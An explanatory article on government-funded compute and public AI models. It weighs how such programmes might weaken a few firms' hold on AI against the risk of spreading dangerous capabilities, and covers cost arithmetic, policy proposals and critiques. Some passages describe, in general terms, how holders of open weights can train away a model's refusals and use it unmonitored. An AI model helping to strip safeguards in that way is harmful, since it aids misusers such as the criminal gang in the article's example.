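# Public compute and public AI: breaking up control of AI versus spreading dangerous capabilities

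## What public compute and public AI are, and why they are disputed

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Public compute is compute that a government owns, funds or buys and then allocates to users on public terms. Public AI is broader and covers AI infrastructure and models with public access, public accountability and lasting public funding. The United States, Britain, the European Union, India and China all have public compute programmes, and several states have also paid for AI models that anyone can download.

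Governments have mixed motives for the spending. Davies and Vipra (2025) mapped these programmes in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that examines the social effects of AI. They drew partly on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, and found that common aims were scientific research, support for domestic companies, and access to machines that otherwise only large private firms can afford. Many supporters also hope public provision will loosen a few technology firms' hold on AI. Critics, many of them from AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, reply that wider access may also put dangerous tools within reach of people who would misuse them.

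### How a model uses compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the main stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

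Researchers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is roughly:

number of accelerators × useful operations per second on each × seconds of running

A thousand accelerators that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A hundred of the same chips would take 1,000 days, by which time the leading firms would have moved on. So besides the total number of chips in a public facility, it matters how many one project can use at once, and for how long.

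Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. This takes far less compute than pre-training, but often much human labour. One variety, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can transfer abilities from a strong model to weaker ones with relatively little compute, even when the strong model's developer keeps its weights private.

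Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. The newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, use more per answer than earlier models. An organisation with no accelerators, and no money to rent them, can do little with a large model even if the model itself is free.

After training a model, the developer decides who gets the weights. It can keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or it can publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. People often call published models "open source", but most are only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training data and code.

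Open weights let a user keep sensitive records on its own premises or adapt a model to a language that large firms neglect. But a company that releases weights can no longer cut off an abusive customer or fix a flaw for everybody at once, as it can when it serves a model only from its own machines. Nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites may take a model down, which stops casual misusers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away without the developer seeing it.

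Even when a model's weights are published, users still have to pay for the chips and electricity to run it. *If open source is to win, it must go public*, a 2025 paper, therefore compares AI models to a lighthouse whose light everyone can use but which ship owners pay for through dues. Because of these costs, advocates of public AI tend to ask for both open models and public compute. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that commissioned a white paper on the subject, recommends both, along with investment in skills.

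### What "public" can refer to

People attach the word to quite different things, and some of the disagreement comes from their having different ones in mind.

The simplest form of public compute is a machine that the state owns, such as Isambard-AI, a British system in Bristol designed mainly for training and running AI models. Elsewhere, the state buys time on private machines. India first planned a single public-private cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator. Under its IndiaAI mission, approved users instead choose among private suppliers and the government pays part of the price. In other schemes, companies contribute resources, often as cloud credits or hardware. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions.

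A government can also pay for a model, whoever owns the machine that trained it. One example is Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland's federal institutes of technology. Finally, a government can offer public services built on such models. For example, a free assistant running on a publicly funded model could be available to any resident through the local library. It would be a public option, meaning a publicly provided service that people can choose to use alongside or instead of private ones. Services like this are the least developed part of public AI. Davies and Vipra found that most existing programmes serve researchers and that applications in the public interest remain neglected.

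These arrangements differ in who has control. A public body holds Isambard-AI's hardware and can refuse a user. With rented cloud time, the hardware stays with a private company, often a hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), which also receives the payment. Once a model is released, nobody, public or private, can shut it off.

Advocates also disagree on what "public" should require. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public AI infrastructure, requires affordable access for everyone, ultimate public control, and funding that keeps the results available permanently. The Mozilla Foundation puts more weight on uses that the market neglects, and Common Wealth, a British think tank, wants public ownership of AI itself. Much public compute falls short of public AI by any of these standards. For example, a publicly funded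 research cluster may offer the public nothing directly if its users keep their models to themselves.

### Two worries: concentration and proliferation

Concentration is control of AI by a few firms, and deconcentration means spreading that control among more firms, institutions or people. Concentration can arise in chips, cloud capacity or the models themselves. Everyone else then has to build on the leading firms' terms. Those firms decide what access costs, who gets it, what it may be used for and whether it continues. Davies and Vipra describe researchers and smaller organisations who struggled to secure even modest computing resources and came to depend on Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Public AI Network attributes concentration to the high fixed costs of compute, data and specialised staff, and to the advantage firms gain from their users' feedback. It expects AI companies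 to do as search engines and app stores did, offering generous terms at first and raising prices once customers cannot easily leave.

A related worry, often raised in the same debates, is dependence on foreign suppliers. Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to use and govern a technology without such dependence. Sovereignty does not necessarily spread control more widely, since a state that builds up one national champion may gain it while leaving its own citizens with as few suppliers as before.

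Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, including ones who would misuse it. Ten thousand more schools using a translation model would not count, because the capability is not dangerous. The capabilities that worry people include real help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) applies it to a range of developments, including small models and decentralised training, that make AI less visible to regulators and harder to control.

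The same measure can both reduce the concentration of control over AI and spread dangerous capabilities. Suppose that only three companies offer a model good enough to find serious flaws in software, and that they keep the weights private. A hospital that wants to test its own systems has to rent access from one of them. A criminal gang has to do the same, and must also get past the company's safeguards and monitoring. If a government then pays for an equally capable model and publishes the weights, the hospital can run the model on its own machines and small security firms can build products on it. The three companies lose some of their power over both. But the gang can also download the weights, train the model not to refuse its requests, and use it without being monitored.

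*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. It lists market deconcentration as a benefit of releasing weights, and tampering and the developer's loss of visibility as misuse risks.

The example is deliberately stark, and two details would change it. The first is whether an equally capable model was already free to download. If so, the government's release would give the gang almost nothing new, and the hospital less than it seems. What a release or a facility adds to the harm people could already do is usually called its marginal risk. The second detail is compute. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the added danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced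 actors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is less reassuring, and cites the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026, which came in small and compressed versions suited to local machines. The infrastructure for advanced training runs, meanwhile, keeps concentrating, so fewer firms can end up able to build the best models while more people can run capable ones unsupervised. If a shortage of chips is holding a misuser back, free time at a public facility that does not check its users removes that obstacle.

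Competition advocates and AI ethics organisations tend to stress the risks of concentrated control of AI. The Public AI Network names misinformation, biased automated decisions and unemployment as social risks that firms neglect in their race for position. Much of the AI safety community puts more weight on proliferation, because it has in mind harms on the scale of a pandemic, which a single successful misuser might be able to cause.

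The two sides of this dispute overlap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes from within the safety community, calls misuse of open models a troubling risk but also thinks that open weights could be "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". He declares himself neutral and reports that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much compute, and that open models are only a partial remedy because they need compute too. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but it sells closed models and so has a commercial stake in which open models count as dangerous. Critics have accused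 it of wanting to ban open models to protect its business, which it denies. Safety researchers also have reasons to want public provision, since some research on the inner workings of models requires the weights, and universities can rarely afford the computers.

### What the dispute turns on

The effects of public compute depend a good deal on its scale. If public machines are much smaller than those of the leading firms, their users cannot train a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best at the time. Public compute would then do little to break the firms' hold on the frontier, and it would not create new frontier capabilities either. Smaller machines could still matter for fine-tuning and distillation, which need far less compute.

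A government that wants an alternative to a few dominant companies will probably still depend on them, buying its chips from one and perhaps renting data centres from others. The two camps can examine together whether the spending creates a competitor or only brings these companies more revenue, since both would consider the second outcome a poor use of public money.

Added risk is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues consider this marginal risk a reasonable yardstick but hard to apply, and they warn that small increases, each tolerable by itself, can add up to a large one.

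Controlling access may offer some common ground. A facility can check who its users are, ask what they intend to do and withdraw their computing time. It keeps those powers under structured access, which means letting people use a model or machine through a controlled service instead of handing it over. It is less clear how widely control of AI would be spread under such conditions, because whoever grants access also holds power.

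The underlying disagreement is about which danger is worse, and it could persist even if people agreed on every fact above. Each side thinks the other's mistake would be harder to undo. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model openly later but can never close one that is already open. The Public AI Network fears being locked in to private infrastructure that is accountable to nobody, and thinks this has already happened once, with the platforms of the last few decades.

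## The case for a public alternative to the large AI firms

Advocates of public AI start from the way costs work in this industry. A company pays to train a model before it has any customers, and then spreads that cost over however many customers it wins:

average cost per user = cost of developing the model ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user

Suppose two companies each spend $500 million on equally good models, and each user costs $20 a year to serve. With 100 million users, a company breaks even at $25 a year. With 10 million, it has to charge $70. The smaller company will lose customers to the larger one even if it is just as competent, and its cost per user will rise as they leave. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. The cost of serving users weakens the larger company's advantage, because a company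 pays it again for every user. If each user cost $200 a year to serve, the break-even prices would be $205 and $250.

### Who holds the chips, the cloud and the data

*White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Bertelsmann Stiftung, sees features of a natural monopoly across the layers of the AI industry. Nvidia sells an overwhelming share of the chips. Google and Amazon design some of their own, but most other developers depend on Nvidia. Microsoft, Google and Amazon control about two-thirds of the world cloud computing market, according to *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024). That figure dates from early 2024 and covers only capacity for rent, so it leaves out the machines that companies such as Meta and xAI run for themselves. *White Paper on Public AI* counts five companies that could afford to build both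 the data centres and the models: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Other developers mostly rent, and often from companies that also invest in them. The three big cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. An estimate from the same year, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was that start-ups paid as much as 80 to 90% of their early funding to cloud providers. A cloud company can therefore profit from a start-up whether or not the start-up succeeds, and it may end up buying it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, conclude in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, an essay from 2023, that a government cannot break the oligopoly by funding start-ups. (The same worry applies to public spending on compute.)

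Data adds to the large firms' advantage. They get feedback from their many users, and some own platforms that produce text nobody else can use. In March 2025, for example, Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, with his social network, X.

The evidence of concentration is weaker for models than for chips or cloud capacity. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek offer strong models cheaply or for free. DeepSeek at first seemed to show that a newcomer could train a leading model at far lower cost. Sieker and colleagues say that later analysis suggested otherwise, but they cite an essay by Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek. Cheap models may not stay cheap, however. The Public AI Network cites search engines and app stores as warnings, and Sanders and colleagues add ride-hailing, where Uber and Lyft used investors' money to keep fares low for a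 decade and raised them once they had squeezed out competitors.

### Why regulation might not be enough

A government that accepted these arguments could regulate the firms or enforce competition law against them. Advocates of a public alternative generally favour doing so, but for several reasons they think it would not be enough.

One reason not to rely on regulation alone is that it may not happen. Sanders and colleagues accept that strong, prompt legislation might remove the urgent need for public AI, but they saw no sign of it in the United States in 2024. That reason no longer applies if Congress acts. A more lasting reason, from the Public AI Network, is that regulators know less than the firms they oversee and that a firm can leave a market whose rules it dislikes. In 2024, for instance, Meta declined to release a new version of its Llama model in the European Union. On this view,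 regulation lets a society slow the technology down but not choose its direction.

Joshua Tan and his co-authors argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that a rule can stop a company from doing harm but does little to make anyone supply what the market neglects. Their example is GPT-SW3, a Swedish model built to make up for ChatGPT's poor performance in Swedish and other Nordic languages. Their claim about rules holds for most AI regulation so far, but not for regulation in general. Governments have long required railways and telephone companies to serve customers they would rather ignore, and some advocates of public AI would apply similar laws to AI.

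### How a public competitor would discipline private ones

The theory of the public option is that a dependable alternative limits what private firms can get away with, even if most people never use it. The Public AI Network describes the result as a floor under quality and a limit on price. The limit can be written out:

highest price a private firm can charge = public price + value of its extra quality + cost of switching

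Suppose a public assistant costs $5 a month, and users would pay $10 a month more for a better private one and another $3 a month to avoid moving their files and habits. The private firm can charge up to $18 before they leave. If the public assistant falls behind and users would pay $40 more for the private one's quality, the limit rises to $48 and hardly restrains the firm. So a public competitor does not have to match the best private model, but its influence on prices shrinks as it falls further behind. Easier switching would also strengthen the public option even if its quality stayed the same, which is why the Public AI Network wants governments to support standards that let people move their data and change models easily.

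A public model could also influence how private firms behave. Sanders and colleagues want one that learns from public-domain works, material the government has licensed and data that citizens have agreed to share. The people who rate its answers would work under American employment law. If such a model worked well, private developers could no longer claim that scraping the web or hiring cheap gig workers abroad was unavoidable, and customers who cared about these practices could use the public model instead.

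### The Vanderbilt proposal

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal, is a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It proposes that the federal government build and run its own data centres, train models on them, organise public data for that purpose and hire the engineers to do the work. Rather than rely on competition alone, it pairs these public options with the kind of regulation that American law has long applied to railways, telephone networks and power companies.

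The regulation would have three main parts. Structural separation stops a company that owns essential infrastructure from also selling services that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal companies, because a railway could overcharge their rivals. In AI, lawmakers could separate chip making, cloud services and model development. If they separated all three, Google, which does all of them, would have to give up two. Nondiscrimination rules would require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms. Limits on foreign ownership would apply to the parts of the industry that matter to national security.

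The proposal's two parts, a public data centre and regulation, each cover a weakness in the other. The data centre gives the government an alternative if private suppliers fail it. The government will still buy a good deal from private companies, and regulation is meant to keep enough of them in business to compete for its contracts. The engineers the government hires could also judge contractors' offers better. Sitaraman and Pascal blame outsourcing for failures such as the launch of the federal health insurance website.

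Sitaraman and Pascal argue against a common view in Washington that the United States should leave its largest AI companies alone so that they can beat China. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has argued that breaking up American technology companies would hand the market to Chinese ones. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that a country that depends on a few large companies also depends on the people who run them. Their main example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army used after the Russian invasion. Musk acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. They also note that many of these companies have factories, customers or investors in China, so their interests may not always match those of the US government.

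The Starlink case is good evidence that dependence on a private supplier can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence on whether a government could build an equally good alternative. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to produce more innovation and cite the federal government's record of funding research, but funding research is a different job from running a cloud service. They also discuss Bell Labs, the laboratory of the telephone monopoly AT&T, which defenders of big technology companies often mention. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that AT&T was heavily regulated at the time, but it was still a monopoly, so Bell Labs supports their case for regulation better than their case for competition.

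Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that if AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten humanity, public officials in a secure facility should be the first to encounter it, because they answer to the public and have long experience with nuclear weapons and disease samples. This would move power from companies to the state, which is not the same as spreading it. They explicitly take no position on whether developers should release weights, so their proposal would allow the government to keep its best models closed.

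### What the other advocates would build

Schneier and Sanders care most about who makes the decisions about AI. They think people will soon treat AI systems like butlers and include them in every conversation and purchase, while the systems quietly serve the interests of the companies that own them. Their remedy is democratic control over what data a model learns from, what behaviour its trainers reward and whose interests come first when interests conflict. In their view, governments would not need to own the chips, the data centres or most of the applications.

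Some advocates of public AI reject the cheaper option of having the government buy or license private models, because the public would still have no say in how companies trained them. They also object to relying on non-profit developers, since a non-profit can change its purpose without asking anyone, as they think OpenAI did.

By 2024, Sanders and colleagues, with Norman Eisen as a third author, were proposing an agency called the Centers for AI Services, named after the one that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. It would build general-purpose models and offer them to everyone at a reasonable price, perhaps with a basic chatbot, and leave specialised products to private firms. They suggested making it about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. At today's development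 costs, that budget would pay for only a few leading models, and the agency would also have to serve the public and pay its staff.

The Public AI Network has broader ambitions. Its three requirements, access, accountability and permanence, could apply to a dataset as well as a chatbot. It sorts possible projects into three groups. "Horizontal" platforms are public versions of single ingredients, such as compute, data or models, that other developers can build with. "Vertical" platforms are complete services for the public, like the BBC or the US Postal Service. New public goods, such as a public medical assistant, would do things that markets neglect.

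The network listed several public computing programmes and public models that existed in 2024, including Singapore's SEA-LION, which is built for Southeast Asian languages. Under complete public AI services, it wrote "None, Yet". Such services would compete most directly with ChatGPT, so the theory of the public option had not yet been properly tested in AI.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is more comfortable with the market. It credits private companies with significant innovations but thinks they will concentrate on a narrow set of profitable uses and neglect others, such as detecting illegal mines or delivering medicine to people's homes. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Mozilla asks lawmakers to fund open infrastructure and research, enforce competition law, reward public AI projects financially and protect workers in the industry. According to The Decoder,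 Mozilla does not want public AI to replace private companies. Its version is closer to a network of many projects than to a national service.

Sieker and colleagues are the most cautious about what governments can own. They think public control of the whole industry is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, at the level of compute, so they prefer a public institution that coordinates separate efforts on compute, data and models. The institution would provide computing time, especially for open-source projects, and build shared datasets under rules that stop companies from simply extracting their value. It would also support small specialised models and one "capstone" model, which would be close to the best private models and fully open source, including its code and data as well as its weights.

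Their scale of "publicness" shows how they expect governments to reach that goal. It runs from level one, commercial software that anyone may use, to level six, Spain's Alia, which combines public data, models and computers. Projects in between count as progress, such as the EU's AI factories at level three and OLMo, a fully open model that relies on commercial compute, at level five. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) apply the approach to Europe's dependence on a small group of foreign firms in a later brief, *European Public AI*.

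These proposals would have quite different effects on proliferation. A federal agency could keep its weights and sell access, while nobody could withdraw a capstone model close to the frontier once it was released. The white paper treats that permanence as an advantage, because no company could then take the model away.

### Why free weights are not enough

*If open source is to win, it must go public* mainly argues that the public should pay for more than open models, even if capable ones already exist. Tan and his co-authors call weights on their own "inert". Somebody has to pay to run the model, do the post-training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, connect it to search and other tools, and keep it up to date. Private companies do this work for their own products and often keep the methods secret. Open models also miss out on user feedback, because it is scattered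 among the many organisations that run their own copies.

They compare the result to a public library in which every book is free but the collection has grown so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a private guide. In practice, only people who can afford a guide can use the library.

Hosting companies offer open models at modest prices. Tan and his co-authors accept that this works at present but argue that it may not last, because a host can change its terms and Meta's licence for Llama allows the company to revoke permission. They also use download figures to show how much the open-source world relies on private developers. In late May 2025, one version of Llama had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000 and a version of OLMo had 29,000. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated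 systems can fetch the same model many times, but the differences are very large.

They propose public funding for the whole life of a model, including running it, and public institutions to host and maintain it. According to the Public AI Network, public developers without public compute have to release their weights to make a model available at all, and private hosting companies then earn money from it while the developers keep looking for grants. Public hosting would help private companies too, and Tan and his co-authors admit that Meta would benefit if taxpayers paid to run open models.

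"Inert" is too strong for small models, which a competent person can run on a good home computer. Tan and his co-authors acknowledge the progress in small models but think they lack much of what makes a commercial service useful. Bare weights are therefore much less useful to a school with no technical staff than to a skilled programmer, including one with bad intentions.

### The market-liberal objection

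Market liberals, who generally trust competition over state provision, disagree with the advocates and think the market is working. They say that companies are improving their models quickly, prices are falling and millions of people use good systems for free. Investors bear the loss when a private model fails, whereas a public agency with a bad model may ask for a larger budget. Governments pay lower salaries than technology companies, take longer to buy things and have to satisfy politicians who disagree about what a chatbot should say. A subsidised public service might also take customers from the small companies it was supposed to help.

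The advocates accept some of this. Schneier and Sanders concede that public AI might be worse and slower to improve, but think broad access would be worth it. Sanders and colleagues mention the Webb space telescope, which cost billions of dollars and took decades longer than planned, but add that private projects also overrun. Otherwise the advocates rely on past public projects. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Tan and his co-authors add GPS and the Hubble telescope.

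These examples show that governments can manage difficult technology. But most were projects with a definite goal, and private contractors did much of the work. Warp Speed paid pharmaceutical companies to develop and make vaccines, which is close to the public-buyer model that Schneier and Sanders reject. A public AI service would need to keep improving for years as its private competitors did. The BBC is a better comparison because it has held an audience against commercial rivals for decades, but it has not had to replace its main product every few months.

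Sitaraman and Pascal also reply that public AI would complement private investment, not crowd it out. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that public AI would discipline private firms. Firms lower their prices when they would otherwise expect to lose customers, so a public option that posed no threat of taking their customers would have little effect on them. Sitaraman and Pascal's version partly avoids this problem, because it could serve only the government and still give officials a credible alternative when they negotiate contracts. That would save public money but do much less for the ordinary users the other advocates have in mind.

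A public service also depends on governments that change. Sanders and colleagues worry about this, saying that a society cannot uproot an essential technology every four to eight years. They would give control to democratic institutions that act in good faith, but they do not explain what would happen if an administration did not. The Public AI Network goes a little further and suggests user fees, or ownership structures in which representative public bodies have the final say. A service that supported itself through fees would be harder for a hostile government to defund, but it would have to charge enough to cover its costs while competing with companies that can afford to lose money for years.

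## The objection that public compute money flows back to the large firms

Some of the sharpest critics of public compute dislike concentrated control of AI as much as its advocates do. They work on AI ethics and competition policy, and they think a government that buys computing power to weaken the large technology firms will mostly be paying those same firms.

The objection took shape in 2021, when the federal task force designing the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers computing time and data, asked for public comments. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations that study the social effects of AI, advised the task force not to build shared infrastructure. They thought the government could only license it from the large technology companies, so a plan to "democratize" AI would entrench those companies. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder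 of AI Now who signed the submission, said in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* that the plan would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" unless the government fundamentally changed it.

### How public money could strengthen the incumbents

If a government rents cloud capacity for its researchers, the cloud company keeps part of the payment and spends part on chips, mostly from Nvidia. Whittaker argued that only the largest firms could supply this capacity, because it takes billions of dollars, a great deal of software and hundreds of engineers to keep the machines running. She pointed out that even the CIA bought its AI infrastructure from Amazon.

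Supporters of the resource gave similar reasons for renting. John Etchemendy, who directed a Stanford institute that had campaigned for it, called building a government supercomputer centre "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. The submission quotes him as evidence that the plan was always to hire the cloud companies. It also notes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led the national commission that promoted the idea, and that executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle served on it.

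"Subsidy" is an imprecise word for this spending, because a company that sells computing time gains only the difference between the price and the cost of supplying it, and it might have sold the same time to somebody else. The sums are also small by the industry's standards. According to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), the full version of the resource would cost $2.6 billion. Microsoft alone announced in 2024 that it would invest $4.7 billion in Italy over two years. The critics' case therefore depends less on the money than on what researchers and officials come to rely on as customers.

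Software can tie researchers to the large firms. Nvidia's GPUs use the company's own programming system, CUDA, and a research group that has spent years writing code for it cannot easily move to another company's chips. Cloud companies likewise provide the tools researchers work with. Students who learn these tools later choose them again as employees or as heads of their own laboratories.

Public compute money may also pull research agendas towards the large firms' interests. AI Now and Data & Society attribute the advances of the 2010s to powerful computers and web data held by a few companies, rather than to new ideas. In their account, university computer science then turned towards the questions those companies favoured, and work that needed expensive industry machines gained the most prestige. A programme that hands out computing time would reward more of that work. Their history gives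 too little credit to ideas. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was a breakthrough, though it came from Google.

They also expected regulation to become harder once a national research programme ran on the companies' machines, though they said little about how. An agency might hesitate to act against a supplier it could not replace. But the US government was already a large cloud customer when it sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023 under competition law, so a government can still sue a company it buys from.

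The submission was too pessimistic about the cloud when it said there was no plausible way to build such a resource without depending on the industry's platforms and tools. Britain has since built Isambard-AI, and the pilot of the US resource includes time on government supercomputers. Governments can therefore do without a rented cloud, but so far they have found the chips and their software much harder to avoid. Davies and Vipra found that many governments even rely on hardware companies to train their staff.

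### Training in public, running in private

Even when a supercomputer is publicly owned, cloud companies may soon benefit from the work done on it. In an essay in AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024), the economist Cecilia Rikap considers the EU's AI factories, which offer start-ups time on public supercomputers and help with using them. She expects the start-ups to train their models there and then sell them on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, because that is where the customers are. Even Meta, which trains its own models, offers them through all three. Rikap describes the industry as a stable core of large firms surrounded by a turbulent ring of smaller ones, so more start-ups in the ring means more business for the core.

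In *Political Economy of the Private AI* (2026), Leevi Saari, a policy fellow at AI Now, and Boxi Wu observe that most European public programmes provide compute for training, often for one big run, while most future demand for compute, and most of the profit, will come from running models. The public side therefore "hands over" a finished model to the private cloud market. Saari and Wu call this "handover blindness" in a longer study, *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (2026).

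Suppose a public facility gives a start-up €50 million worth of computing time to train a model, and running the model for its users then takes €30 million of computing a year. Over four years, the cloud company that hosts the model takes in €120 million and the public facility receives nothing. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that cheaper models do not remove the cloud companies' advantage, because customers still pay for computing with every answer. But some of the €120 million would have gone to the same cloud company anyway, for running somebody else's model. Hosting the publicly trained model on a commercial cloud is a missed chance to weaken the large firms, but it adds to their revenue only if the model attracts new users.

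The evidence that start-ups end up on the big clouds is fairly good. In the AI Now collection, an analysis of prominent European AI companies found that some used a mix of public machines, several clouds and smaller firms that specialise in renting out accelerators, but that this variety disappeared as companies grew. Mistral formed a partnership with Microsoft, and the Finnish developer Silo AI offered its Nordic-language models through Google's cloud. Euronews (2025) reported similar findings about Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic from SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies. Mistral has since tried to get out of this position. By June 2025 it was moving into the cloud business itself, as Saari and Kaltheuner's *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, an AI Now newsletter, reported, but few start-ups have the money to do the same.

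### Access without a say in what gets built

Another objection would apply even to a programme that paid the large firms nothing. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, told Marketplace that she was not sure wider access was "the right end goal". She said that employers and governments often use AI to cut costs, hold down wages or watch people more closely, and that widening access might only bring in "a slightly larger handful of companies". She would start with a problem and then ask whether AI was a good way to solve it.

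Suppose a university wins public computing time to build a system that flags suspicious claims for welfare benefits. The researchers gain access to compute, but the claimants have no more say than before over whether the system should exist or what happens to people it wrongly flags. Whittaker wanted oversight to centre on people in the claimants' position. A similar complaint now applies to Europe, where Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* finds that industrial policy favours large, centralised infrastructure and compute-heavy development, with little coordination between this and how businesses might use AI.

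AI Now and Data & Society proposed spending the money differently. The National Science Foundation had already put $220 million into AI research institutes. The two groups wanted the foundation to fund neglected subjects at the institutes, including law, anthropology and history, and to stop companies from co-funding them. They also suggested scholarships, posts for social researchers in federal agencies, and public forums where the communities most harmed by AI could influence its design and use. Whittaker also wanted federal money for audits of corporate systems.

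Some of this work needs compute too. To find out whether certain training data caused a bias in a large model, an auditor may have to retrain the model without that data, which few universities could afford. The two organisations also did not say who would have to act on the forum's advice. Rikap is more specific. She wants a European institution, independent of companies and of individual governments, to oversee a public cloud and publicly governed models. That independence would protect the institution from a hostile government but make it harder for voters to remove its managers.

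### How the risk differs between programmes

The Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison of public compute programmes supports part of the critique. Davies and Vipra sorted the programmes into four groups, each with its own weakness.

| Form of provision | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public machines | US Department of Energy supercomputers | May spread money too thinly across different kinds of compute |
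| Public machines built for AI | Britain's AI Research Resource | May entrench monopolies unless the government also acts to shape the market |
| Networks of smaller facilities | China's city-owned data centres | Unproven at national scale with very large investments, and leaves chip making untouched |
| Subsidies for private compute | IndiaAI | May simply subsidise incumbents |

The objection that public money subsidizes large firms applies best to the last family. Some interviewees said that governments could end up partly paying for a large domestic company to rent compute from a large foreign one, a deal the two might have made without help. With public machines, the risk is instead that companies train models on them and keep all the value.

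Governments can also weaken their bargaining position by insisting on hardware made specifically for AI, because fewer suppliers sell it. Many users do not need the most sought-after systems, since most researchers and start-ups mainly want small clusters of GPUs for development work. Davies and Vipra relied on interviews, which can show which risks officials and experts recognise but not how much money has reached the large firms.

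### The conditions critics attach

Many of the critics would accept public spending if it came with conditions. They often cite the European Chips Act, under which the EU subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, as a warning. In the AI Now collection, Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk say that the Act imposed no social or environmental conditions on the companies it paid, and kept the public out of the negotiations.

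Ownership is the most ambitious condition. Rikap's public cloud would run models as well as train them, which would deal with the handover problem. It would also be expensive, because the state would have to keep paying for computing, or charge users for it, for as long as the models were in use.

Procurement rules are easier to change. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament, and Simona de Heer complain in the same collection that public authorities must choose the cheapest bid. EU law does allow authorities to consider quality and environmental or social factors, but they often decide on price. Davies and Vipra suggest that public facilities set aside some capacity for testing hardware from smaller firms and buy equipment that follows common standards. They admit that a facility with too many incompatible systems would be hard to use.

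Other conditions concern who gets computing time and what users must do in return. Davies and Vipra would have independent bodies allocate it, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, and would stop officials from moving straight into jobs with the firms they had dealt with. Users might have to publish their findings and share their trained models, though they could still sell products based on them. Governments rarely ask for a share of the profits and more often require open publication. If that includes a model's weights, it could help misusers as well as small firms. AI Now and Data & Society warned in 2021 that access rules would do little to prevent later harm, because a company could put an academic model to uses that nobody had reviewed.

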